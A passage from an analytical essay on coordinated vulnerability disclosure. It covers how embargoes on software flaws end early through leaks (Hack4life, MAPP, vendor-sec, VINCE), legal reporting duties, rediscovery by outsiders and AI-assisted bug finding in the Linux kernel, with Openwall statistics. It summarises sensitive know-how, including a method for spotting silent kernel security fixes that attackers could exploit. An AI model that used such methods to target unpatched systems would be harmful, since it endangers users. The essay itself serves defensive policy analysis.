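Hack4life was not trying to protect users by pushing vendors to fix flaws faster. On Friday 21 March a fourth document appeared, an email in which a CERT/CC analyst warned web portals that spammers were abusing their links. Fisher (2003) reported in *More CERT Documents Leaked* that hack4life promised to post future reports at 7 p.m. on Fridays, so that attackers would have the whole weekend before administrators returned to work. The source document for the June post included sample code for making the links safe, but hack4life (2003) announced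 in *-10Day CERT Advisory on PDF Files* that this part would stay private.

#### Insider or intruder?

CERT/CC was sure that the text came from messages it had sent to vendors, but less sure who had taken it. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability handling, thought one of the 50 firms or one of their employees might be responsible, according to CNET News' *Hacker Says He Leaked Info on Unix Flaw*. He also told Wired that an intruder might have broken into a vendor's system, and CERT/CC advised the vendors to look for signs of this.

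Hack4life claimed to be an intruder, but press accounts differed on whose computers were breached. Some outlets reported a theft from CERT/CC itself, while CNET, as quoted in LWN's *Linux in the news* (2003), reported a theft from a firm that had been working with CERT/CC. Hack4life told the IDG News Service that the leaked reports came from "a recent computer intrusion" and denied any affiliation with CERT/CC. The motive was mainly "fun and amusement", with some anger at how slowly CERT/CC published.

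The June leak is the best evidence on the question. *Hacker tips CERT's hand on Linux/PDF flaw* (Roberts, 2003) reports that, according to CERT/CC's manager, Jeffrey Carpenter, CERT/CC received the PDF report only after the March leaks, so a single theft in March can't account for the June leak. Whoever was responsible still had access three months later, either as an employee or through a vendor's compromised mail that the vendor had failed to detect even after CERT/CC told it to look. Carpenter was confident that one of the companies was at fault but could not say which (Fisher, 2003, *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak*). An employee seems the simpler explanation, but an undetected intruder would have left the same evidence.

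CERT/CC's precautions did little to help in either case. It encrypted its unpublished advisories, which protects them on the way to a vendor but not after the vendor has opened them. Members of the Internet Security Alliance, an information-sharing group, also paid CERT/CC for advance notice. In January Mark Litchfield of NGS Software had threatened a boycott after learning that the Alliance had received his firm's findings weeks before the public did. Nobody has linked the Alliance to Hack4life, but researchers who reported flaws to CERT/CC might not have realised how widely their reports were shared.

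### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its monthly fixes, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the fixes. MAPP members, unlike Linux distributors, don't write or ship the patches. Excluding a firm weakens its customers' protection but leaves no product unfixed, so Microsoft has more freedom than CERT/CC to restrict membership.

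#### What Microsoft established in 2012

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match information the company had shared with MAPP members. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that the researcher who had found the flaw recognised his own work in the code, which also contained Microsoft's markers.

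In May, Microsoft attributed the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security firm, and removed it from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Wee did not say whether the firm had acted deliberately or who had received the code.

The patch was already out, so this leak did not end an embargo early. It gave attackers a head start on writing an exploit, but the public code could only crash a machine, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take one over. The case is still important because the 2012 code carried marks of its origin, which made the leak traceable, unlike the ordinary text that Hack4life posted, which dozens of companies had received.

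#### What Microsoft suspected in 2021 and 2025

In early 2021 attackers broke into large numbers of organisations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Microsoft reportedly investigated whether a Chinese group had learned of the flaws through MAPP, but it did not publicly blame any member. Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* reports that Microsoft remained committed to the programme and to its members in countries including China and Russia, while continuing to weigh the benefits of sharing against "the risk of early disclosures". China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the country opposed all forms of online attack.

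The timing in the 2025 case is more suggestive of a leak. Microsoft sent MAPP members information about a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, three times between 24 June and 7 July. Attacks on SharePoint servers started on 7 July, according to FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The attackers got into at least half a dozen US government agencies. Microsoft attributed the attacks to Chinese groups.

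The first attacks came before the fix was released on 8 July, so the attackers can't have learned of the flaw by studying the patch. That leaves a leak or an independent source. A leak from MAPP fits the dates, but the last of the three notices went out on the day the attacks began, so only the earlier ones would have left much time to prepare. Microsoft's notices were also not the only possible source, since a researcher had demonstrated the attack in May at a hacking contest in Berlin. FDD treats the coincidence as strong evidence against the Chinese members. It is a reason for suspicion, but Microsoft's finding was about who attacked SharePoint, not who told them how.

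#### The limits

Microsoft nevertheless reduced Chinese firms' access in August 2025. By July 2026 its restrictions named no country and applied to any partner legally required to report vulnerabilities. Microsoft gives these partners general information six hours before the monthly release, without proof-of-concept code, the sample attack that shows a flaw is real. Other partners can progress to 24 hours' notice and then to five days'. A few are invited to help Microsoft test its guidance.

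An applicant must also disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties, show that it can protect Microsoft's data, and sell no tools for attacking networks. Members report after 10 and 30 days on what they did with the information, and those that fall short risk suspension or expulsion.

These limits address both known problems. Withholding the sample code would have prevented the 2012 leak in the form it took, and six hours is very little time to build an attack and choose targets. In the SharePoint case, the first notice went out fourteen days before the fix. A partner on the five-day tier now gets about a third of that time, and a partner on the lowest tier gets less than a fiftieth. But a defender with six hours may also struggle to write and test a reliable detection rule, so suspicion of Chinese firms may leave the customers of honest ones less protected.

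### Break-ins on the shared lists

Zardoz was a private mailing list, started in 1989, on which system administrators discussed Unix security holes that were not yet public. Its organiser vetted people who asked to join. Hackers who could not join targeted members' computers, because each member's saved mail was a copy of the discussion. One careless subscriber could therefore expose the list's contents, and old messages remained useful to hackers wherever administrators had not fixed the holes they described.

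Two decades later the same thing happened to vendor-sec, the central private list on which Linux distributors and other makers of free software shared details of embargoed flaws before linux-distros replaced it. Marcus Meissner of SUSE moderated the list and helped run its server. On 3 March 2011 he announced on the public oss-security list that he had found a break-in the week before (Meissner, 2011, *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*). The intruder had probably used it to read the list's mail.

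A timestamp dated the intrusion to 20 January, but Meissner thought it might have begun earlier, so at least 42 days passed before the announcement. Anything members sent to the list in about the first five weeks, before Meissner found and disabled the backdoor, must count as exposed. He did not know how the intruder had got in and warned that the backdoor might reappear, so he asked people to stop sending embargoed issues to the list.

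Meissner posted this at 19:12 and went out. The intruder read the announcement, got back in and destroyed the server's installation. At 01:24 Meissner wrote again to say that the machine was off and that everyone should consider the list "dead and gone".

The server was old, and Meissner and his fellow administrators no longer had time to keep it secure. The intruder did not need to bribe or fool any of the 80 to 100 people who received the list's mail, so their discretion would have made no difference. There is no public record of which flaws the intruder read about or what became of them, so anywhere from none to all of the embargoes during those weeks could have leaked silently.

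Meissner then asked whether the community still needed a closed list. He noted that distributors got less out of it than they had five or ten years before, since more software projects now handled their own disclosure. He suggested either splitting the list into smaller groups, such as separate ones for Linux and BSD makers, or keeping it as it was with more encryption. The successor lists, linux-distros and distros, adopted parts of both ideas. Their per-subscriber encryption protects mail in transit and in the archive. It protects less against an intruder who controls the server while it processes a message, because the server has to read the message before encrypting it for the other subscribers.

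On 1 April 2011, someone signing as Zardoz asked to join the list that was replacing vendor-sec. The person claimed to have had a backdoor on the vendor-sec machine and asked the organisers to move it to the new one. Solar Designer, who was setting up the new list, called the message a "very nice, and timely" reminder in *Closed list* (2011). He wrote that the trade-off was the same as in 1989 and that people were perhaps a little wiser.

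### The CUPS report of 2024

By 2024 CERT/CC had moved much of its coordination from email to a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where finders and makers discuss a case together. In September of that year a report from VINCE appeared on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data.

Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher, found several flaws in CUPS, the printing software that most Linux systems use. An attacker could combine them to create a fake printer on someone's computer and run commands on that computer when the user printed something. Margaritelli reported this to the maintainers, the OpenPrinting project, on 5 September. The maintainers also discussed it on VINCE and settled on 6 October for publication. According to Openwall, one of them planned to bring the flaws to the distros list on 30 September. That never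 happened, so the list can't have been the source of the leak.

On 23 September Margaritelli announced on X that he had reported a flaw affecting all Linux systems, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. He did not name the software, and the post soon disappeared from view. The report appeared on BreachForums the next day. According to OpenPrinting's *cups-browsed Remote Code Execution vulnerability*, the participants learned of the leak through VINCE on 26 September and agreed to publish at 20:00 UTC that evening. The embargo lasted 21 of its planned 31 days.

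Mark Esler of Canonical wrote in *CUPS printing system vulnerabilities* (2024) that the original report was online in full, including working attack code, and that an embargo "no longer exists" once that happens.

Nobody has established how the report got out. Margaritelli blamed VINCE, and told CyberScoop that he had not submitted the information anywhere else. His account of which copy leaked is persuasive, because the forum post reproduced his VINCE submission, but it doesn't identify who took it. Somebody may have broken into VINCE, stolen a participant's password, or copied the text from their own legitimate account. In May 2024 CERT/CC told vendors that they could not yet control which of their staff had access to which cases. A large distributor's whole security team could therefore read a report that only two or three people needed, and compromising any one team member's laptop would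 have been enough to leak it.

An intruder with full control of VINCE could have leaked any open case, but published reports of the leak mention only this one. That is weak evidence that the leak came through a single VINCE account rather than a general breach, because the CUPS report was also the one everybody was suddenly curious about. Margaritelli had kept the details secret but had announced that the vulnerability existed, how serious it was and that the software's makers already knew about it. Anyone with access to VINCE could then have guessed which case he meant. The leak followed within a day, which may be a coincidence but would be a surprising one.

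The harm was modest. Michael Sweet, the author of CUPS, had already prepared patches, and Canonical had most of its fixes in place by the time of publication. OpenPrinting also considered the flaw overhyped. Few internet servers run the affected program, and the attacker's commands run under an account with few privileges, only after someone prints to the fake printer.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since prepared its own replacement. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* gave 17 September 2026 as the launch date and required all reports meant for CISA to go through the new platform after 17 November. CERT/CC's portal remains available for other reports. US officials had also considered a single point of contact for all vulnerability reports in March 2003, after the Hack4life leaks. One well-run platform is easier to defend than many separate mailboxes, but an intruder who breaks into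 it gets access to more reports.

### Laws that add a government to the embargo

The law may also require a participant to disclose a secret. Although this is not a leak in the ordinary sense, it has a similar effect on the embargo, because an organisation that the other participants did not choose learns the secret.

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of the flaws, whether or not a fix exists. They also prohibit anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

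A Chinese computer maker that learns under embargo that its products share a flaw with other makers' products has two days to tell the ministry. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an embargo among several makers. Today it would probably apply to a company like Lenovo if Intel briefed it on another flaw like Meltdown. Anyone who includes such a company in an embargo should assume that the Chinese government will learn of the flaw too, however loyal the company's staff are.

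The rule requires a product's maker to report a flaw but only encourages other companies that learn of it to do so. On paper, a Chinese MAPP member therefore did not have to tell the ministry about SharePoint, but practice may be stricter. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it as well. Most Chinese security firms will have understood from this that the ministry expects such reports.

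Critics fear that the ministry passes the reports to intelligence agencies, which can use the flaws for attacks until they are fixed. In its annual security report for 2022, Microsoft wrote that the growing use of unknown flaws by Chinese groups probably reflected the first full year of the rule. China responded to the MAPP suspicions in a statement to Bloomberg, quoted by Windows Central, that its laws safeguard data security and oppose cyberattacks. A government could also want early notice for an innocent reason, to protect its own networks. The increase Microsoft observed is consistent with the critics' view but has other possible causes, and no publicly documented case traces a flaw from a maker's report to the ministry and then to an attack.

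The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a similar duty with a much higher threshold. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report any flaw in those products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

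More than 50 security specialists objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They argued that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which intelligence services might misuse and foreign hackers would try to steal. They also thought the deadline would distract makers from writing the fix and discourage researchers from reporting flaws. They wanted the duty dropped or postponed until after a fix was available.

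Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but added some protection. The national team that first receives a report may, on security grounds, delay sending it to its counterparts in other countries. In exceptional cases, the maker can ask that ENISA receive only limited information until the report is shared more widely.

The reporting threshold is the better answer to the objection. An ordinary embargo does not trigger the European duty, because nobody has evidence of attacks. The OpenSSL embargo of January 2026 would have gone ahead without a report to any government. The duty begins when a participant discovers that an attacker is already using the flaw, and at that point CERT/CC would advise ending the embargo anyway. The specialists' worry about theft still has some force, because the platform will hold flaws that attackers are known to use and that remain unpatched for a few days or weeks.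 Vendor-sec shows what can happen when such a store is poorly secured. But attackers already know the flaws on the European platform, whereas the Chinese ministry receives flaws that attackers may not have found.

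## How do outsiders learn of a flaw without a leak?

Heartbleed came out early because a second team found it, and Meltdown mostly because outsiders read the patches that Linux developers were preparing in public. Outsiders can find a flaw or read public patches without help from a careless or disloyal participant, so vetting participants and encrypting their mail does little to prevent early disclosure of this kind.

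### Fixes that appear in public code

Anyone can watch the development of the Linux kernel. A programmer who wants to change it emails a patch to one or more of about 200 public mailing lists, other developers criticise it there, and a maintainer then adds the final version to the code repository as a commit. Developers usually discuss security fixes by private email instead, so the commit appears without public discussion, and its neutral description often doesn't mention a vulnerability. A major release contains more than 10,000 commits, and developers commonly believed that nobody would notice a few quiet fixes among them.

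Ramsauer, Bulwahn and colleagues (2020), in *The Sound of Silence*, showed that outsiders can identify these fixes by their lack of public discussion. From May to December 2019, they collected 516,197 messages from the public lists. Their program scored each pair of commit and mailed patch from 0 to 1 by how similar the descriptions and changed lines were, since maintainers often edit a patch before adding it and an exact comparison would have failed. It found a mailed counterpart for about 96% of the 30,396 commits from the same period, leaving 1,240 that nobody seemed to have discussed in public.

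Most of these commits had innocent explanations. The program automatically excluded 112 that undid an earlier change or came from Linus Torvalds. Many others were ordinary patches that maintainers had forgotten to send to a mailing list. One maintainer had done this 40 times and was surprised to hear it. But 29 of the commits fixed 12 vulnerabilities, and the developers who wrote the fixes confirmed every one.

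An attacker could have run the same search with little effort. It left 1,128 commits for a human to read over 207 days, or about six a day, which the researchers thought would take an experienced developer ten minutes a day. Reading every commit would have taken more than three hours a day. Three of the 12 fixes came from Jann Horn, who had reported Spectre and Meltdown, so an attacker who watched for his name would have found a quarter of them.

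The head start could be long. Ubuntu 18.04 received nine of the 12 fixes 14 to 179 days after they became public, with a median delay of 59 days. Debian 10 received eight of them 2 to 61 days late. Ubuntu's other three fixes were in place one to five days before publication. Two of those concerned relatives of Spectre, and the kernel developers had given distributors the patches privately.

These findings are from Linux in 2019. The researchers studied the record after the fact and could not tell how many secret fixes they had missed. They wrote no exploits, so an attacker would still have had to turn a suspicious commit into an attack. Their method also can't detect security fixes that developers discuss openly, because those have a normal public history. The first fix for Dirty Frag, in 2026, went through a public list, and somebody still recognised it as a security fix.

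### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Copy Fail, which became public in late April 2026, was a nine-year-old flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with help from the firm's AI tools. Distributors had no advance notice, and the kernel's security team will not warn some users before others. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the team is concerned only with getting bugs fixed and cannot sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body.

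Lee's discovery prompted another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Kim found two in the kernel's networking code, together known as Dirty Frag, that had much the same effect as Copy Fail. He reported them privately to the kernel developers on 30 April. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he also submitted patches to netdev, the public mailing list for kernel networking.

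On 5 May the maintainer Steffen Klassert added the fix for the first flaw to a public repository. Two days later, on 7 May, Kim sent the details and a working exploit to linux-distros. According to the timeline in Kim's write-up, which john_strinlai quoted on a discussion forum, the list agreed to an embargo until 12 May, on the condition that Kim would publish everything if a third party published the exploit first. The fix was therefore already public when the embargo began.

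This odd order follows from the kernel's rule that the fix comes before any notice to linux-distros. The developers could have held the fix back for a few days, but it went through the ordinary public channels. Even after a fix is public, Openwall sometimes allows a short embargo on the full details, because a patch often reveals little about why it matters.

This time the commit revealed enough for an outsider to work out an exploit. Brad Spengler, a security developer, publicly remarked that the commit resembled Copy Fail. Someone using the name SiCk read it, saw how to attack the flaw, and published an exploit on 7 May, the day Kim wrote to the distributors. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to oss-security, SiCk (2026) denied having had contact with anyone under the embargo or knowing the planned date. SiCk also told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into",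 and said that no AI had been involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

Kim had blamed an "unrelated third party" without naming anyone, and SiCk could speak for only one of the exploits in circulation. James (2026), of the Gentoo distribution, welcomed SiCk's statement in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* because he had seen several people confused about what happened. Their confusion is understandable, since an exploit had appeared on the same day that about 20 organisations received the secret, and without SiCk's account most observers would reasonably have suspected one of them. The 2025 SharePoint case rests partly on a similar coincidence of dates, and Dirty Frag is a reason to give such coincidences less weight when there is another way to learn of the flaw.

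After consulting the distributors, Kim published everything the same day, including the second flaw, which SiCk's exploit did not use. On the morning of 8 May, Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026, in *Dirty Frag*) confirmed that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw but that no released kernel fixed the second. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had published patches and mitigations by the end of that day, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. Administrators who could not wait had to switch off parts of the kernel, which also disabled a common protocol for encrypting network traffic. Microsoft saw limited attacks that day that may have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

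The agreement with linux-distros probably made things somewhat worse for users in the short run, because it kept two flaws secret together and released both when an outsider had found only one. But Kim had also sent his patch for the second flaw to a public list, where many people were looking by then. On 13 May, the company V12 Security published another related flaw, Fragnesia, apparently without warning anyone. By Kim's analysis, the first Dirty Frag fix had accidentally made Fragnesia possible, although V12's own description implied that the flaw was older. On 21 May, Kim announced on Openwall's oss-security list that one patch now covered four publicly disclosed variants of Dirty Frag and another covered Fragnesia.

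The distributors had at most a few hours' warning of Dirty Frag and none of Copy Fail. An embargo among fewer distributors would have failed just as quickly, and so would a shorter one, unless it had ended within the day. An embargo that began before the fix was public might have helped.

### How often two people find the same flaw

SiCk had a commit to read, but other outsiders find a flaw without any hint, as Codenomicon found Heartbleed. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often that happens. Both considered intelligence agencies that keep flaws secret for their own use. Such an agency leaves the public exposed if somebody else discovers the flaw, so it needs to know how likely that is.

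*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Ablon and Bogart for the research institute RAND, examines 207 exploits that a private research group wrote between 2002 and 2016. According to a summary in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), about 40% of the underlying flaws became public over the whole period, but the risk of a flaw becoming public through independent discovery was only 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. The average exploit remained usable for 6.9 years.

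*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the bug records of four open-source projects to measure how often separate parties reported the same flaw. It included only flaws rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where it also included medium ones. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) were reported by at least two parties.

| Sample | Period | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
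|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, privately held exploits | 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.7% within a year, under 1% within 90 days |
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

In the version they published in July 2017, Herr and colleagues put the rate higher, at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier explained the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). The team had trusted the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database, but Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand.

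The remaining gap between the two studies comes mostly from what each one counted. The RAND exploits came from specialists who chose flaws for their usefulness in real operations, and RAND checked whether a flaw one group had kept secret later became public. Herr and colleagues counted reports to software makers, which include many flaws that are easier to find. The people reporting them were often searching the same few products, sometimes with the same tools and for the same rewards. RAND's sample was also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 flaws, or 61% of the set. Roughly 60% of the whole set affected closed-source software, whereas Herr and colleagues studied only open source.

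Both methods miss people who find a flaw and say nothing. A rival intelligence agency that discovered one of the RAND flaws and used it quietly would not show up in the results, and criminals don't report their discoveries to Google. Honest researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could count second finders only until then. For OpenSSL that window might be as short as seven days, which may partly explain its low rediscovery rate. OpenSSL's records credit only Neel Mehta with Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the data. Other errors inflate the count. Some reporters use several names to collect more than one reward. Others follow a successful colleague into the same piece of code, as Kim followed Lee, so their discoveries are not independent.

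The higher figures are the better guide for embargoes, because an embargo normally covers a flaw that somebody has reported to a maker. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first. For Chrome, 6.9% of all flaws had a second finder by the end of the first month, and 9.5% by the end of the third. A 14-day embargo on a typical Chrome flaw would have faced a rediscovery risk of a few per cent. On RAND's numbers, spread evenly over the 90 days, the risk would have been below 0.2%. Even by the higher estimate, rediscovery was unlikely to spoil any particular two-week embargo in the 2010s.

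### What AI has changed

By 2026 the kernel's developers were regularly receiving duplicate reports. Willy Tarreau, who maintains stable versions of the kernel, said in March that its private security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux security list almost unmanageable*. On 8 May, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that the list had received about one duplicate a day in the previous week. He had also asked an AI model running on his own computer to search the kernel's networking code for a certain class of bug, and it found a recently published one without any hint from him.

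If reports were still arriving at March's pace, one duplicate a day would mean that roughly 10% to 20% of reports repeated an earlier one, close to the rates that Herr and colleagues found in 2017. The comparison is loose, since it rests on one week and the kernel reports include many less serious bugs, but it suggests that the speed of duplication has changed more than its frequency. Kroah-Hartman told iTnews that different groups now report the same problem within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the Chrome data, a third of the second reports came more than a month after the first.

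On 6 May Torvalds proposed that the kernel treat any security bug found by AI as public, reasoning that other people could find it with the same more or less standard tools. Kroah-Hartman agreed "violently", and by the middle of the month the rule was in the kernel's documentation. According to the text in The Mail Archive, it applies even when reporters have good reasons to think their bug is still secret. Reporters must still withhold the reproducer, the program that demonstrates the bug, and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Previously, the documentation let people report a flaw on a public list if it was trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanner. The new rule requires public reporting for everything found with AI. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* presents the rule as a response to the recent flood of reports.

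Torvalds also had a practical reason. People who report to a private list cannot see what others have sent, so they keep reporting the same bugs, and maintainers spend their time pointing them to weeks-old fixes. On a public list, the second finder can see the first report. This argument would hold even if no attacker ever used the bugs.

Kroah-Hartman also gave a weaker reason. He argued that AI companies train later models on what earlier ones produce, so a bug that somebody discusses with a model is in effect public. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted by iTnews, replied that an embargo of at most 14 days is much shorter than the time it takes to train a new model. Dahlman seems right about embargoes of that length, but his reply does not address the main point, that separate people now give the same code to similar models and get the same bugs.

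Torvalds limited his argument to standard tools and excluded "nation-state level efforts", but the rule covers any use of AI. The difference matters when somebody finds a flaw with an offence-capable model that only a few organisations can use. Most outsiders can't repeat the search, so the flaw may stay secret longer than one found with a public model. It is unlikely to stay secret from everyone, because similarly capable developers may reach similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did, announcing in December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

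### Whether a few days of secrecy still help

Tarreau argued that embargoes no longer keep flaws secret from attackers. If one user's AI model found a bug, another user's model can find it too, and criminals may already have been exploiting it for weeks or months. Secrecy then mainly keeps users and distributors uninformed. He thought withholding the exploit was more useful, because it slows down the unskilled attackers who, in his view, do the most damage. Jeremy Stanley, who had been tempted to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws, also thought nobody should use AI to write the patch or description of a flaw still under embargo.

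Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected on the same mailing list that people may not have found a flaw just because anyone could, and that announcing it draws the attention of many who would never have looked. He pointed to Dirty Frag, which had a public exploit and its own website before there was a complete fix. He also asked whether the new rule could at least be temporary, since the kernel contains a limited number of bugs. Tarreau answered that the last month had shown otherwise and that the documentation could change again.

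Dirty Frag supports Peisach's point about attention. Spengler's public remark identified the commit as worth studying, and several more variants followed the publicity within two weeks. It also supports Tarreau, because the embargo did not stop SiCk. Their disagreement depends on how often attackers independently find the bugs that AI users report, and neither man had figures for that. The duplicates give only a rough lower limit, since they count only people who report what they find. But if one report in five or ten was a duplicate that week, most of the flaws had no second honest finder in the days before a fix.

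A few days' notice can be enough for a distributor to prepare a fix. In the 2019 data, Ubuntu's users could install three of the fixes on the day the flaws became public, because Ubuntu had them one to five days earlier. After Dirty Frag, the fastest distributors needed about a day to produce something, and several large ones needed longer. The planned five days would have given them time to build and test the packages for the first flaw, and probably to finish the fix for the second. People who install updates weeks late would still have been exposed, but everyone else would not have had to choose between an unpatched kernel and a partly disabled one.

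The shortage of people to write and test fixes makes this preparation more valuable. The Record reports that in March 2026 HackerOne paused one of its programmes that pay for bug reports because open-source maintainers could not keep up with the discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned a few weeks later of a coming "patch wave". Dahlman thought that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easier to repair, and that shortening or dropping embargoes won't fix this.

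After Fragnesia appeared, Jan Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, accepted that the usefulness of embargoes was "shrinking dramatically", but he could not accept publishing an exploit without notice, apparently to advertise an AI product. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues had suggested that developers prepare fixes for the most severe flaws in private with the distributors, release those fixes everywhere at once, and handle all other flaws in the open.

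That still seems a better division than the kernel's, which depends on how somebody found the flaw rather than how much damage it could do. Copy Fail, one of the worst Linux flaws in years, is a hard case for the kernel's rule. Theori found it with AI, so today the report would go straight to a public list, and distributors would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

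## How often do embargoes end early?

Most of the embargoes described so far became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. Estimating the rate requires a record that also includes embargoes that went as planned, such as the one Openwall publishes for the linux-distros lists. For every flaw reported there, the record gives the time the report arrived, the planned disclosure date in the reporter's words, and the time the flaw appeared on the public oss-security list.

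Gentoo and later Amazon compiled these figures, and then for a while nobody did. Solar Designer took over when the lists gained a sponsor (*announcing sponsorship; distros list statistics for 2023*, 2023). He went back through that year's emails and released his source files and script so that others could reproduce the figures. The tables now cover 364 embargoes.

| Year | Embargoes | Mean length (days) | Median length (days) | Early ends |
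|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 20.96 | 7.03 | 4 |
| 2024 | 56 | 6.95 | 7.41 | 0 |
| 2025 | 79 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 1 |
| 2026, January to October | 139 | 8.62 | 6.73 | 5 |

This count treats an embargo as ending early if the flaw reached oss-security at least one calendar day before the originally planned date, even if the participants had agreed to an earlier date. It leaves out one doubtful case from 2025, a Linux networking flaw that came out one day before its final planned date but eleven days after its first.

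The 79 embargoes in Openwall's table for 2025 lasted a total of about 549 days, and the 139 in the table by Openwall (2026) lasted about 1,198. Six of these 218 embargoes (2.8%) ended early, or roughly one for every 290 days of embargo. Including 2023 and 2024, ten of 364 ended early, which is practically the same share.

The tables can't show whether embargoes became more likely to end early in 2026. Early ends rose from one in 2025 to five in 2026, but the lists were also handling twice as many reports a month. If early ends were spread randomly across reports, at least five of the six would have fallen in 2026 about 30% of the time.

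### What ended them

| Flaw | Reached the lists | Planned date | Published | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd | 23 December 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 28 December 2025 | The reporter posted it |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May 2026 | 12 May | 7 May | Exploit written from a public fix |
| Kernel ptrace flaw | 14 May 2026 | 20 May | 15 May | Exploits written from a public fix |
| uutils coreutils | 19 August 2026 | 26 August | 20 August | Already public elsewhere |
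| PHP | 19 October 2026 | 22 October | 21 October | Unknown |
| eMudhra certificates | 19 October 2026 | 2 November | 20 October | Unknown |

Only one embargo ended early in 2025, when the person who had reported the flaw published it. Greg Dahlman had noticed that systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, now opened a remote-login service on many virtual machines without anyone asking for it. Malicious code inside a container, which is supposed to be sealed off from the rest of the machine, could reach that service. Dahlman's message to the public list, *Systemd vsock sshd* (2025), described the flaw in full before the 6 January release date given in its first line.

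That line suggests the disclosure was a mistake, since few people would announce a future release date in a message that already discloses the information. On 8 January Solar Designer, apparently unaware of what had happened, asked whether anything remained to be disclosed. Dahlman (2026), in *Systemd vsock sshd*, replied that the login service was "the only really embargoed information" and had been on the public list for a while. Dahlman held the secret, so this was a leak in the broad sense, but none of the lists' members caused it and vetting them more strictly would not have prevented it.

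A week after Dirty Frag, the ptrace case followed the same pattern and involved some of the same people. Ptrace is the kernel feature that lets one program inspect another, as a debugger does. The security firm Qualys found that an ordinary user could exploit it to access files that a privileged program still had open while shutting down, and so read the machine's password file or take full control. Qualys reported this to the kernel's security team on 11 May, and the fix went into the public code on 14 May. Qualys waited until then to write to linux-distros, as the kernel's rules advise.

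By then Brad Spengler, who had also pointed out the first Dirty Frag commit, had published a short analysis of the fix. SiCk, who had written the Dirty Frag exploit, then published two exploits for this flaw. The list's members told Qualys to go straight to oss-security, and the embargo lasted less than three and a half hours. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) notes that Jann Horn, who had reported Spectre and Meltdown, had proposed a patch for the same problem on a public mailing list in October 2020.

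Qualys still held back its full advisory and the four exploits it had written while the distributors finished their packages. It published the advisory on 20 May, the planned date (Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026)). The secrecy had ended five days earlier for anyone who could use SiCk's code, but attackers without the skill to adapt that code to other targets had to wait.

The uutils project rewrites the standard GNU command-line tools, and its version of one of them loaded code from a temporary file that any user of the machine could overwrite. Funk (2026) posted *uutils coreutils 'stdbuf' uses LD_PRELOAD on a world-writable temporary file* to oss-security a day after the report reached the private list. The planned disclosure date was dropped with the remark that "the issue is already disclosed publicly", and Openwall links to a comment on the project's public bug tracker. It is unclear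 who posted the flaw there or whether that person knew about the embargo.

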